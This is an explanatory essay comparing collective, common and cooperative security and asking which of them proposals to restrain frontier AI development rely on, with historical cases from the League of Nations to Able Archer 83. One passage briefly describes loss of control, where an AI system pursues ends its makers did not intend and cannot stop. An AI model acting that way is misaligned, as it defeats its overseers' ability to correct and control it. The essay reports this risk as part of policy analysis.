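# Common, Collective and Cooperative Security, and Which of Them AI Restraint Proposals Invoke

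## Why states fear each other, and what limiting AI would mean

Collective security, common security and cooperative security are three ideas in international relations about how states can be safe from one another. They differ over whom a state should rely on and what should happen when somebody cheats. Diplomats and scholars developed them during the twentieth century with armies, fleets and nuclear missiles in mind, and the same questions now arise over artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, company heads and a few legislators want states to limit, slow or jointly supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. Such plans, known here as AI restraint proposals, ask a government to hold back from something that could make its country stronger when a rival government might not.

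### Promises that nobody enforces

Courts, backed by police, can enforce contracts between people, but no comparable authority stands above states. The United Nations can condemn a great power and international judges can rule against it, but neither can force it to comply. Specialists call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler rather than disorder. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained that, as a result, a policy that would benefit every state if all adopted it can be disastrous for a state that adopts it alone.

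He took an illustration from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if every man stays at his post, and then all of them eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter likes stag better than rabbit, so nobody starts out wanting to cheat. But a hunter who suspects that another will run has a reason to run first, and if he voices the suspicion the others begin to doubt him too. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harsher game, because each player does best by cheating while the other keeps faith. Applied to two states that have agreed on a limit, with 1 as the best outcome for the state in question, the rankings look like this:

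| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states keep the limit | 1 | 2 |
| This state cheats, the other keeps the limit | 2 | 1 |
| Both cheat | 3 | 3 |
| This state keeps the limit, the other cheats | 4 | 4 |

Players who meet only once in a Prisoner's Dilemma do better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, they can sometimes do better by cooperating. In either case, Jervis argued, cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from cheating, lose less by being cheated, or have more reason to expect the other side to cooperate.

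Officials do reason like this. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The writer concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning that if neither side built, both would be in the same position and would have spent nothing.

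States also face problems that the hunters do not. A government that keeps its promises today cannot bind its successors, so a rival also has to worry about the next government. States also face the security dilemma, in which many steps that make one state safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind.

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War shows how states come to fear each other. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended. Germany began to build a powerful fleet of its own. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became the stronger one, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain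 nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, so the rivalry was not a mere misunderstanding. But the British often overlooked that they could hold German colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well.

The severity of the security dilemma depends mostly on what a state stands to lose if it keeps a bargain and the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis's example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was nearly certain. The two sides disagreed about how much the United States would lose by falling behind, and people in the AI debate disagree about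 the same question.

### Threats, allies and agreed limits

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Pakistan's nuclear arsenal is an example. Pakistan lost its eastern half in the 1971 war with India, India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and India's conventional forces were gaining an advantage over Pakistan's. Noor (2023), whose *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Doctrine* is sympathetic to Islamabad, explains that Pakistani leaders saw nuclear weapons as the main way to dissuade India from another major war. India then developed Cold Start, a doctrine of swift attacks that its planners hoped would be limited enough to avoid a nuclear response. Pakistan responded in 2011 by testing the Nasr, a battlefield missile with a range of 60 kilometres. A Pakistani official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), a Washington research institute, described the aim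 as deterring everything from limited incursions to all-out war.

A threat works only if the other side believes it and wants to avoid the threatened harm. Noor points out that a threatened response is implausible if it is far out of proportion to the provocation. If it is too small, the adversary may decide to absorb the blow. Deterrence between India and Pakistan has had mixed results since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They have not fought a full-scale war, but Indian aircraft struck Balakot, in Pakistan, in 2019, and the two countries fought for four days in May 2025.

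States can also deter attack together through collective defence, an alliance whose members promise to defend each other against outsiders, as the members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) do. The most important such promise during the Cold War was the American one to protect Western Europe, but it was doubtful whether an American president would risk a nuclear attack on American cities to defend a European one. In a later essay, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis answers that the president need not promise anything so stark, because once fighting starts, nobody can be sure where it will end. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Fear of such events helps deter an attacker even when neither side would choose all-out war.

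Deterrence and the security dilemma support opposite policies. A state that arms too little may invite attack, and a state that arms too much may frighten its rival into arming or even striking first. Jervis contrasts 1914, when threats increased insecurity, with Britain's later conciliation of Germany, which ended in war in 1939. He grants that historians dispute how well 1914 fits the security dilemma.

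Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit their weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The idea that enemies should cooperate on military matters seemed strange in the 1950s. The case for it is that two hostile states can both lose a war, in the sense that both would have preferred some other outcome to fighting.

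Governments also limit arms for reasons other than cooperation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three aims that governments have pursued, often in the same treaty: getting rid of weapons, making a surprise attack less tempting, and keeping ahead of a dangerous rival. In the naval agreements between the world wars, Britain and the United States each secured a ratio of ten to six over Japan. A government can therefore propose or sign a limit mainly because the limit hurts its rival more.

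Verification means checking, by inspection, sensors or records, that a party keeps its commitments. The INF Treaty let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watch a plant in Utah. Breakout means leaving or cheating on a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Germany secretly broke the arms limits that the Treaty of Versailles set after the First World War, then announced in 1935 that it had an air force and would bring back conscription. The secrecy left its neighbours less time to react. Inspectors can rarely make breakout impossible, but they can warn the other parties. How much the warning helps depends on how long the cheat still needs to gain an advantage.

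Collective security, under which all members act against any aggressor, took shape in the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1919. Common security, the idea that rivals can be safe only together, got its name from the 1982 report of a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, at a tense point in the Cold War. Cooperative security, a program of agreed limits and openness, dates from a 1992 paper published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, just after the Soviet Union had broken up.

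### What an AI restraint proposal would limit

Companies create a leading AI system through a training run, a very large calculation that adjusts the system's internal numbers until it performs well. Each run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A government that wanted to hold back development could cap the size of training runs, control the chips, or restrict what companies do with trained systems.

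Parts of this already happen, though not by agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. (The Trump administration uses "SI", for "superintelligence", to mean AI in general, though the term usually means AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks.) Washington restricts chips to keep its lead, so the policy belongs with the ten-to-six ratio rather than with any mutual limit. Fortune (2026) describes limits on model releases in the United States in 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

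A limit on releasing AI models would not restrict their use inside the company that built them, and developers now use their own models to help build the next ones. If AI systems did most of that work, development could speed up sharply without the public seeing a new product.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection on the race toward AI that matches people across most tasks. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has visible facilities and fairly narrow uses. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An inspector checking whether a data centre was obeying a limit might have to look into a state's military and commercial secrets, which few governments would welcome. Chips are more promising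 to track because they are physical objects and only a few firms can make the best ones, but counting them does not reveal what they compute.

### Three dangers, and why they differ

Proposals for restraint address at least one of three dangers. The one most familiar to students of war is that whoever builds the most capable AI first could disarm or dominate everyone else. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless. James Fearon doubts that AI could make a deterrent useless, because an attacker would have to find and destroy a nuclear force that uses decoys, random movement and equipment cut off from networks, and could never rehearse the attack in the real world. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe the technology can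 do, so even a mistaken fear could start a war.

Loss of control is a different danger because it comes from the system itself, which might pursue ends that its makers did not intend and could not stop. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to VOA. Brundage is concerned about the period before then, when companies and countries in a hurry skimp on safety and security, with worse results as the systems become more capable.

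Fearon thinks the main threat is that AI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or subvert whole societies. Such misuse would not require a hostile great power or a runaway AI system.

How leaders view a limit on AI depends on which danger they have in mind. If they expect AI to bring decisive advantage, cheating on the limit looks like the best outcome and being cheated looks ruinous, as in a severe Prisoner's Dilemma. If they expect an uncontrolled system to harm its own makers, cheating loses most of its appeal and the situation looks more like a Stag Hunt. If they worry about misuse, they also have to consider who must take part, because a limit between two great powers does little about a dangerous model released in a third country.

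Slowing down may not always be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is the one before very capable AI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, but the competitive pressure Brundage describes gives both firms and states a reason to be secretive.

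### From laboratories to governments

By the summer of 2026 the people building these systems were describing their own position as a dilemma of this sort. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", and that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The petition, as quoted by Fortune, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, so it is milder than some of the coverage.

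In September, company heads Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that development needs to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Donald Trump.

Governments have agreed on less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" late that month. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says its subjects are good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent also said in November that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part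 in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the meeting included this. Neither the dialogue nor the reported agreement caps the size of training runs, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

If the two governments agreed on a cap, each would need a reason to believe that the other would keep it. The reason might be that other states would join to punish a violator, that both sides feared what would happen without the cap, or that each could see enough of the other's data centres to stop worrying. The text of the cap could be identical in all three cases, and its sponsors might call it anything, so neither the text nor the name is enough to show which idea of security a proposal for AI restraint relies on.

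## Collective security: all members against any aggressor

A state might keep a limit because it expects all the other parties to act against anyone who breaks it. Collective security applies that expectation to war. Every member of an organisation promises to act against any member that commits aggression. Stromberg, in *Collective Security*, dates the idea to 1914 and the term to the 1930s, and considers the term a loose shorthand for security that individual nations obtain by collective means. Tsagourias and White, in *Collective Security*, use the term for the mechanism as well as the aim, so that it includes members acting together under rules and methods they set beforehand.

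People drew up such schemes long before the term existed. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a union of European states with a Senate at its centre. Members would bring their grievances to the union instead of fighting over them. If one of them went to war without permission, or ignored a decision, all the others would make war on it under a general they had jointly appointed. Tsagourias and White repeat Frederick the Great's remark that the plan lacked only "the consent of Europe and a few similar trifles".

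The League of Nations put such a scheme into practice. According to Kissinger's *Diplomacy* (1994), Europe adopted US President Woodrow Wilson's approach in place of its traditional alliances and balance of power, even though the United States did not join the League.

### Who promises what

Members of a collective security system agree not to use force to change the status quo, though they can still negotiate for new borders or better terms. They promise to respond together to whichever state attacks, so they don't name an enemy in advance. When fighting breaks out, either a council decides for everyone or each member decides for itself whether it counts as aggression and which side committed it. Every member then responds, by cutting off trade or sending troops, even if it has no quarrel with the aggressor or considers it a friend.

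Inis Claude, an American political scientist and leading scholar of the subject, placed collective security between a balance of power and a world government. Under a balance of power, each state decides for itself whom to oppose and when. Under a world government, states would no longer control the means of war. Under collective security, states keep their armies but commit in advance to how they will use them. Claude was sympathetic to the idea but thought it unrealistic, writing in 1992 that he had concluded some thirty years earlier that nobody should treat its implementation as a serious possibility.

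Charles and Clifford Kupchan, who revived the case for collective security in the 1990s, were more hopeful. They argued that without it, states tend to oppose an aggressor only when it threatens their own vital interests, and use only as much force as they think they need. An attacker can therefore look for a victim that no other state cares about. If all members have promised to respond, the attacker expects a much larger coalition. The Kupchans also thought that regular consultation would ease the security dilemma, because members who share information about their forces have less reason to see each other's weapons as preparations for attack.

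The political scientist Arnold Wolfers insisted on distinguishing collective defence from collective security. In collective defence, the members of an alliance usually know which enemy they fear, so they can plan for it, station troops in its path and practise together. Members of a collective security system can't do much of this, because the aggressor may turn out to be one of them.

The two promises can also conflict. In 1956 Britain and France, both members of NATO, joined Israel in attacking Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States pressed its allies to withdraw while Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. This upheld the rule against aggression but strained the alliance Washington needed against Moscow. Collective security requires governments to accept such strain whenever an ally is the aggressor.

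### The Covenant and the Charter

Governments have twice tried to turn collective security into law for the whole world. Under Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant, members undertook to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against external aggression. Under Article 16, if a member went to war in breach of its promises to settle disputes peacefully, this counted as an act of war against every other member, and the others undertook to cut off all trade and financial relations with it at once. The military obligation was weaker, because the League's Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

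The Covenant allowed a state to go to war in some circumstances if it had submitted its dispute and waited three months after the ruling. Under guidance the League's Assembly adopted in 1921, each member judged for itself whether another state had breached the Covenant. Tsagourias and White therefore describe the League as decentralised and the United Nations as more centralised.

The United States Senate would not accept even this, and the country never joined the League. Much of the opposition was to Article 10, which seemed to commit American soldiers to wars that Congress had not debated. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* generalises the senators' objection, arguing that sovereign states cannot fully bind themselves to act in a hypothetical future case, least of all when acting may mean war. Yet if the pledges are not fully binding, the system becomes one more instrument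 of national policy.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 was meant to fix the League's weaknesses by giving one body the power to decide when and how to respond. Under Article 39 the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 41 it can order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, communications and diplomatic relations. If it judges these inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take action by air, sea or land. Members agree to carry out its decisions.

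The drafters also meant the Council to have troops. Article 43 provides for agreements in which members would place forces at its disposal, but no member has ever concluded one. The Council can make trade sanctions compulsory for all members, but without these forces it relies on authorising willing states to fight.

Article 27 limits the system further. A decision on anything except procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can even veto enforcement against itself. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine.

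In Claude's reading, the veto was a deliberate choice. The founders preferred a paralysed Council to one that voted itself into a world war against a great power, and they knowingly built a system against smaller aggressors. For other cases, Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs, until the Council has taken the necessary measures. This article is the legal basis for NATO. The Charter thus contains a collective security system but also permits the alliances that Wilson had hoped to replace.

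### How much power the promise needs

The promise deters only if the states that keep it are clearly stronger than the attacker. Suppose five members hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of their total power, and an attacker compares its share with the combined share of the states that respond.

| Attacker's share | Who responds | Their combined share | Responders' power for each unit of the attacker's |
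|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | All four others | 70 | 2.3 |
| 30 | All except the member with 25 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 30 | Only the members with 15 and 10 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 55 | All the others | 45 | 0.8 |

If every other member responds, the strongest member faces more than twice its power and has a strong reason not to attack. Deterrence still holds if the second-strongest member stays out. If the third-strongest stays out as well, the two remaining states are together weaker than the attacker, and deterrence fails.

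Collective security depends heavily on trust that members will keep their promises. Suppose the strongest member attacks the weakest, which is certain to fight back, and each of the other three independently keeps its promise to help with probability *p*. The defenders outweigh the attacker if the member with 25 joins them, or if it stays away but the members with 20 and 15 both join. The probability of this is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*². If each promise is 90 per cent reliable, the attacker faces a stronger coalition 98 per cent of the time. This falls to about 63 per cent when each promise is 50 per cent reliable, and to only 36 per cent when each is 30 per cent reliable.

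Even this overrates the system, because states do not decide independently. If the member with 25 hesitates, the others face a harder war and have more reason to hesitate too. They are in a Stag Hunt and can see that one player may abandon the joint effort.

Two aggressors at once cause similar trouble. If the members with 30 and 20 attack together, the other three can only match their strength. John Mearsheimer, a University of Chicago political scientist and one of the best-known critics of collective security, thought a real system could cope with at most two aggressive major powers, and with difficulty. Claude made the related point that collective security assumes a single aggressor, with perhaps an accomplice or two.

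If one member holds 55 per cent of the members' combined power, the others are weaker even if they all keep their word. The Kupchans accepted this and made it a precondition that no state be too powerful for the strongest possible coalition to outweigh. Inis Claude wanted power spread among several great states of similar strength. The Kupchans' condition would also fail if power meant AI computing power and one country held most of it. A coalition probably needs a good deal more than a bare majority of power, because its forces have to arrive in time, work together and accept a common commander.

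### Ethiopia, Korea and Kuwait

The League had some early successes. In 1920 it mediated between Finland and Sweden over the Aaland Islands, and a year later its pressure forced Greek, Italian and Yugoslav troops out of Albania. Neither dispute required it to stop a great power determined to conquer territory.

On 3 October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia. Both countries belonged to the League, so Ethiopia could appeal to Articles 10 and 16. On 7 October the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and within days some fifty member states agreed. In November they banned arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped buying Italian goods and withheld certain raw materials, but not oil, coal or steel. Britain let Italian troops and supplies bound for the war pass through the Suez Canal.

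In December the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, privately agreed on a plan to end the war by giving Italy a large part of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, and Hoare resigned. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

An oil embargo might have stopped Italy. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled Mussolini saying that one would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. That is one man's memory of a boastful speaker, and the United States, a major oil producer, was outside the League. Still, it is hard to argue that the members lacked the strength to stop Italy. Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Germany and were unwilling to lose him over Ethiopia. They let alliance concerns decide their response to aggression, which Wilson had designed the League to prevent.

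On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea. The Security Council met the same day, found a breach of the peace and called on the North to withdraw. Two days later it recommended that members help the South to repel the attack. The Soviet Union could have vetoed both resolutions, but its delegate was boycotting the Council over its refusal to give China's seat to the new Communist government. Sixteen countries sent combat troops under an American commander, though the United States and South Korea supplied most of the force.

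The Council had only made a recommendation, so no member was obliged to fight, and South Korea was not a member. The response was still fast and large, and it preserved South Korea's independence. The war widened when China entered after UN forces drove far into the North, and the fighting lasted until an armistice in July 1953, which left the dividing line close to where it had been.

Wolfers doubted that the Korean War had much to do with collective security. He thought the United States was resisting an attack from the opposing camp, which it would have had reason to do even without the United Nations. Collective security is hardest to honor when a state must fight a friend or fight where it has no stake, and the United States faced neither situation in Korea. The war is better evidence for the more modest claim that a council can lend legitimacy and some extra troops to a war that a powerful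 member already wants to fight.

The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait comes closest to the theory. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, and the Security Council condemned the invasion that day and demanded withdrawal. On 6 August it imposed a near-total trade embargo. In November it authorised members to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January and expelled Iraq's army by the end of February. The Soviet Union, which had been a major arms supplier to Iraq, voted to authorise force. Egypt and Syria sent troops against a fellow Arab government, and Germany and Japan contributed money.

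There is a good case against counting the Gulf War as collective security too. The Council authorised the war without obliging anyone to join it. The American government had its own reasons for keeping Iraq away from the Gulf's oil, and Iraq was far weaker than the coalition. Fakti's *From NATO to Asia* (2026), an unsigned article on a Bulgarian news site, groups the coalition with military alliances, as states that joined against a common threat. Mearsheimer called Iraq an unusual case and added that the coalition took more than six months to assemble, a delay that would make it little help to a state that could fall in days.

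Still, several governments acted against a former friend after a common decision, at some loss to themselves. States can evidently do what collective security requires when no great power objects, the aggressor is obvious and the strongest member wants to act. In Ethiopia's case, the aggressor was obvious, but the other two conditions were not met.

*The Trouble with Collective Security* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 1995) attributes the revival of collective security to the coalition's victory in Kuwait, the end of the two-sided Cold War balance, and the preferences of President Bill Clinton's advisers. Lagon's more skeptical *The Illusions of Collective Security* takes up Earl Ravenal's argument that the idea flourishes after general wars, when the victors briefly agree and have all labelled the losers as the aggressors. If Ravenal is right, the victors' agreement comes before the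 institution and may not outlast the postwar mood.

### Free riders, unclear aggressors and wider wars

Mearsheimer's main objection is that collective security requires members to trust each other. Each must believe that nearly all the others have sincerely renounced aggression and that none will lose its nerve when the time comes to fight. Yet the system exists because some states may turn aggressive, so its designers admit that no state can be sure of another's intentions. He counted nine demanding requirements for the system to work and thought that states, seeing them too, would look after themselves instead.

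The Kupchans replied that he was attacking an ideal version of collective security. They had in mind a family of arrangements, some with binding obligations and some without, and they asked whether organised resistance to an aggressor is better than unorganised resistance. That test is much easier to pass, so the two sides were sometimes arguing about different things.

They argued most directly over free riding, in which each member prefers to leave others to stop the aggressor. Mearsheimer pointed out that even Britain, France and Russia, already allied and at war with Germany, each tried to get the others to bear the heaviest losses. Walt (2025), in *'Collective Security' Is on Life Support*, makes a similar point about major powers whose own interests are not at stake, and concludes that the full version of collective security never existed.

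The Kupchans answered that free riding is just as much a problem without a collective system. If some members default, those that feel threatened can still band together, as they would have done anyway. So they are about as well off as before if the system fails, and better off if it partly succeeds.

This reply holds only if members have kept up their own defences and alliances. As Mearsheimer stressed, a state that trusted the system and let these lapse is worse off when it fails. A cautious member will therefore maintain them, but to its neighbours this looks like doubt about the system, and they lose confidence in it too. The Kupchans have a good argument for setting up the institution, but a state that accepts their argument would still be unwise to disarm.

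It may also be unclear who the aggressor is. Historians still argue over who was responsible for the First World War, and the members of a collective security system would have had only days to decide. Some invasions may even be justified, and Mearsheimer gives the example of Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which drove out Pol Pot's murderous government in 1979. *The Ethics of Collective Security* (Hendrickson 1993) uses examples from the Gulf War and likewise denies that collective action is necessarily good or unilateral action necessarily bad. Friendships between states also bias the judgement. Mearsheimer could not easily imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel, even if the rest of the world had branded them aggressors.

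The Kupchans argue that regular consultation makes it easier to see who is preparing for war, a judgement that states outside any system have to make with less information. The three cases partly support this, since the League took four days to identify the aggressor and the Security Council took less than one. But in all three, an army openly crossed a border. A slow or hidden breach would be much easier to dispute, and members who did not want to act would dispute it.

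In 1992 the German commentator Josef Joffe doubted that the great powers could agree when it mattered. If they are all content with the existing order, he argued, nobody attacks and the system has nothing to do. If they are not, they will not agree on whom to punish. Mearsheimer, himself a critic of the theory, thought this kind of objection unfair because the system is meant to deal with the exceptional state that breaks ranks. The Kupchans accepted that the great powers need compatible views of an acceptable order, but believed that Europe's powers had reached that point after the Cold War and that an institution could help the agreement last.

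Betts (1992), in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War*, also worried that if members did keep their promises, a war between two small states that their neighbours could have contained would draw in every great power. Mearsheimer noted that Western governments had chosen to seal off the fighting in the former Yugoslavia, whereas collective security would have required them to escalate.

The Kupchans answered that members need not respond automatically. They favoured a concert, in which a small group of major powers consults regularly and decides case by case whether to intervene together or to isolate the conflict. A concert avoids the unwanted general war by giving up the automatic response, so an attacker can hope that the major powers will decide not to help its victim. Barry Posen and Andrew Ross, two American scholars, later treated cooperative security as another repaired version of collective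 security.

Mearsheimer argued that a concert is not a form of collective security. Its members cooperate as long as it suits them and the balance of power among them holds, and they do not promise to defend everybody. The only successful example he accepted was the Concert of Europe, which the great powers set up after defeating Napoleon. It worked fairly well from 1815 to 1823, then poorly until the Crimean War ended it.

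## Common security: safety together with a rival

Collective security needs a coalition that can overpower an aggressor without unbearable losses. By the 1960s no coalition could do that to the United States or the Soviet Union, because either could have answered defeat by destroying the victors' cities. Common security addresses this problem by relying on mutual restraint between the rivals instead of a coalition.

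The commission that gave the idea its name began work under Olof Palme in 1980. Its members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States. Others came from neutral and developing countries, and all spoke for themselves rather than for their governments. They adopted their report on 25 April 1982, according to *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a volume of papers from a conference that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held to examine the new idea critically.

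### Why neither side can be safe alone

Palme made the argument to the United Nations General Assembly on 23 June 1982 (*Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*). He said that nobody can win a nuclear war, because the destruction would make the word "victory" meaningless. He also said that the two sides could not keep such a war small, because that would require leaders to stay rational under extreme pressure, communications to keep working, and armies to stay disciplined while their societies fell apart.

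Buying more weapons does not make a country safer, because no country can defend itself against a nuclear attack. Its survival depends on what its rival's leaders decide, so it has an interest in how safe those leaders feel. Palme concluded that opponents "can survive only together", and that peace should rest on "a commitment to joint survival rather than a threat of mutual destruction".

Much of the case for common security depends on the claim that no defence exists against nuclear missiles. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme for a missile shield. A working shield would have let the United States be safe without Soviet cooperation. Nobody has yet built one that could stop a large Russian or American attack, so the claim still holds for those two countries.

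The Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues drew six principles from the argument. Its *Sécurité collective* (1983), the French text of the report that the United Nations circulated, explains them most fully.

1. All nations have a legitimate right to security, whatever their ideology.
2. Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes, though states may still defend themselves and, under the UN Charter, help a victim of aggression.
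3. States should show restraint, which means they stop seeking advantage by piling up arms or by demanding concessions and offering none.
4. Military superiority cannot bring security, so rivals should aim for parity, a rough balance that allows for geography and history.
5. Common security requires states to cut their arms and limit their quality, with special attention to the weapons that most alarm either side.
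6. Governments should not make arms talks depend on political events elsewhere, a practice that diplomats call linkage.

President Jimmy Carter used linkage in January 1980, when he responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by asking the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Palme thought that a limit that makes both sides safer is worth having even when the other side behaves badly, and that governments should not treat it as a reward. The Commission conceded, however, that arms talks will not get far if wider political relations stay frozen.

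### What the rivals do not have to share

The Commission did not expect the ideological gap between East and West to narrow much. It expected their conflicts to continue and thought the two sides only had to keep them from turning into war or preparation for war. Palme told the Assembly that the Commission's members "did not try to find out who was guilty of what", and in the report they declined to decide which superpower was responsible for the arms race. Under collective security, by contrast, members cannot act until they have decided who the aggressor is.

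In *Some Problems With Common Security* (1990), the Canadian social scientist Olson thought this modesty was the useful part. He reviewed three other writers and found that the term meant something different to each. He preferred Arnold Simoni's version, in which neighbours with incompatible political systems can support each other's security as long as they do not fear each other's weapons. Hanna Newcombe wanted common security to supersede nationalism, which would need far more agreement about values than the Commission had asked for. Dietrich Fischer had in mind individual states such as Switzerland, which could hurt an invader badly but could not attack a neighbour.

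Even the modest version of common security requires both rivals to want to survive and each to believe that the other can destroy it. Each also needs some way to learn which weapons the other fears most.

### How one side's fear endangers the other

In the Commission's account, a state that buys weapons alarms its rival, which sees a greater ability to attack and may also take the purchase as a sign of intent. The rival then buys weapons of its own, and political relations get worse. At its most dangerous, this security dilemma leads one side to decide that war is inevitable, that the balance of forces will only turn against it, and that it had better strike first.

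A country that makes its rival fear an attack also puts itself at risk. Suppose Soviet leaders put their losses at 95 if they strike first, at 100 if they wait and the Americans strike, and at zero if they wait and no attack comes. Striking first then looks better to them only if they think the chance of an American attack is above 95 per cent. Now suppose the United States deploys a missile that could kill them before they can give an order, and they now put their losses from an American first strike at 160. They would then strike if they thought the chance of attack was above 59 per cent. The new missile has probably also made an attack look more likely to them.

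Real leaders do not reason this neatly, but Americans are in more danger in the second case, even if their government never intended to attack. Anything that calms Soviet leaders or gives them more time therefore protects American cities too.

Time matters because alarms can be false. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. A missile from the United States took about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, so there was some time to wait for other evidence. If the flight had taken eight minutes, there would have been almost none.

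### The missiles in Europe

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. It replaced older single-warhead missiles, so Moscow could call it modernisation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, people in the West thought the Soviets hoped to intimidate Europeans and perhaps separate them from American protection. The West Germans were especially alarmed.

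In December 1979 NATO ministers decided to station 572 weapons in Europe, made up of 108 launchers for the new Pershing II missile and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. They offered to negotiate at the same time, so this became known as the dual-track decision.

NATO saw the new missiles as restoring a balance, but Moscow saw them as a new danger. A Pershing II could hit hardened targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. American officials said the missile could not reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet officials feared that it could. Each side had deployed or planned weapons that it considered defensive but that made the other more nervous.

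The tension peaked in 1983. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman about the danger of nuclear war through miscalculation. The KGB was already running a programme called "Nuclear Missile Attack", in which its officers looked for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. In response, some Soviet forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions and went on round-the-clock readiness.

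Historians disagree about how close Able Archer came to causing a war. In 1990 an intelligence advisory board reported to the American president that the United States might "inadvertently" have put relations on a "hair trigger", a finding that became public in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) and other coverage. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that obtains secret government documents, found no evidence that the Soviets were about to launch, but did find that both sides' missiles in Europe had made war through miscalculation more likely. Documents it published separately suggest that some Soviet leaders exaggerated their alarm, partly to stop the American deployment. The evidence supports the Commission's account of how fear spreads, but does not show that Able Archer nearly caused a war.

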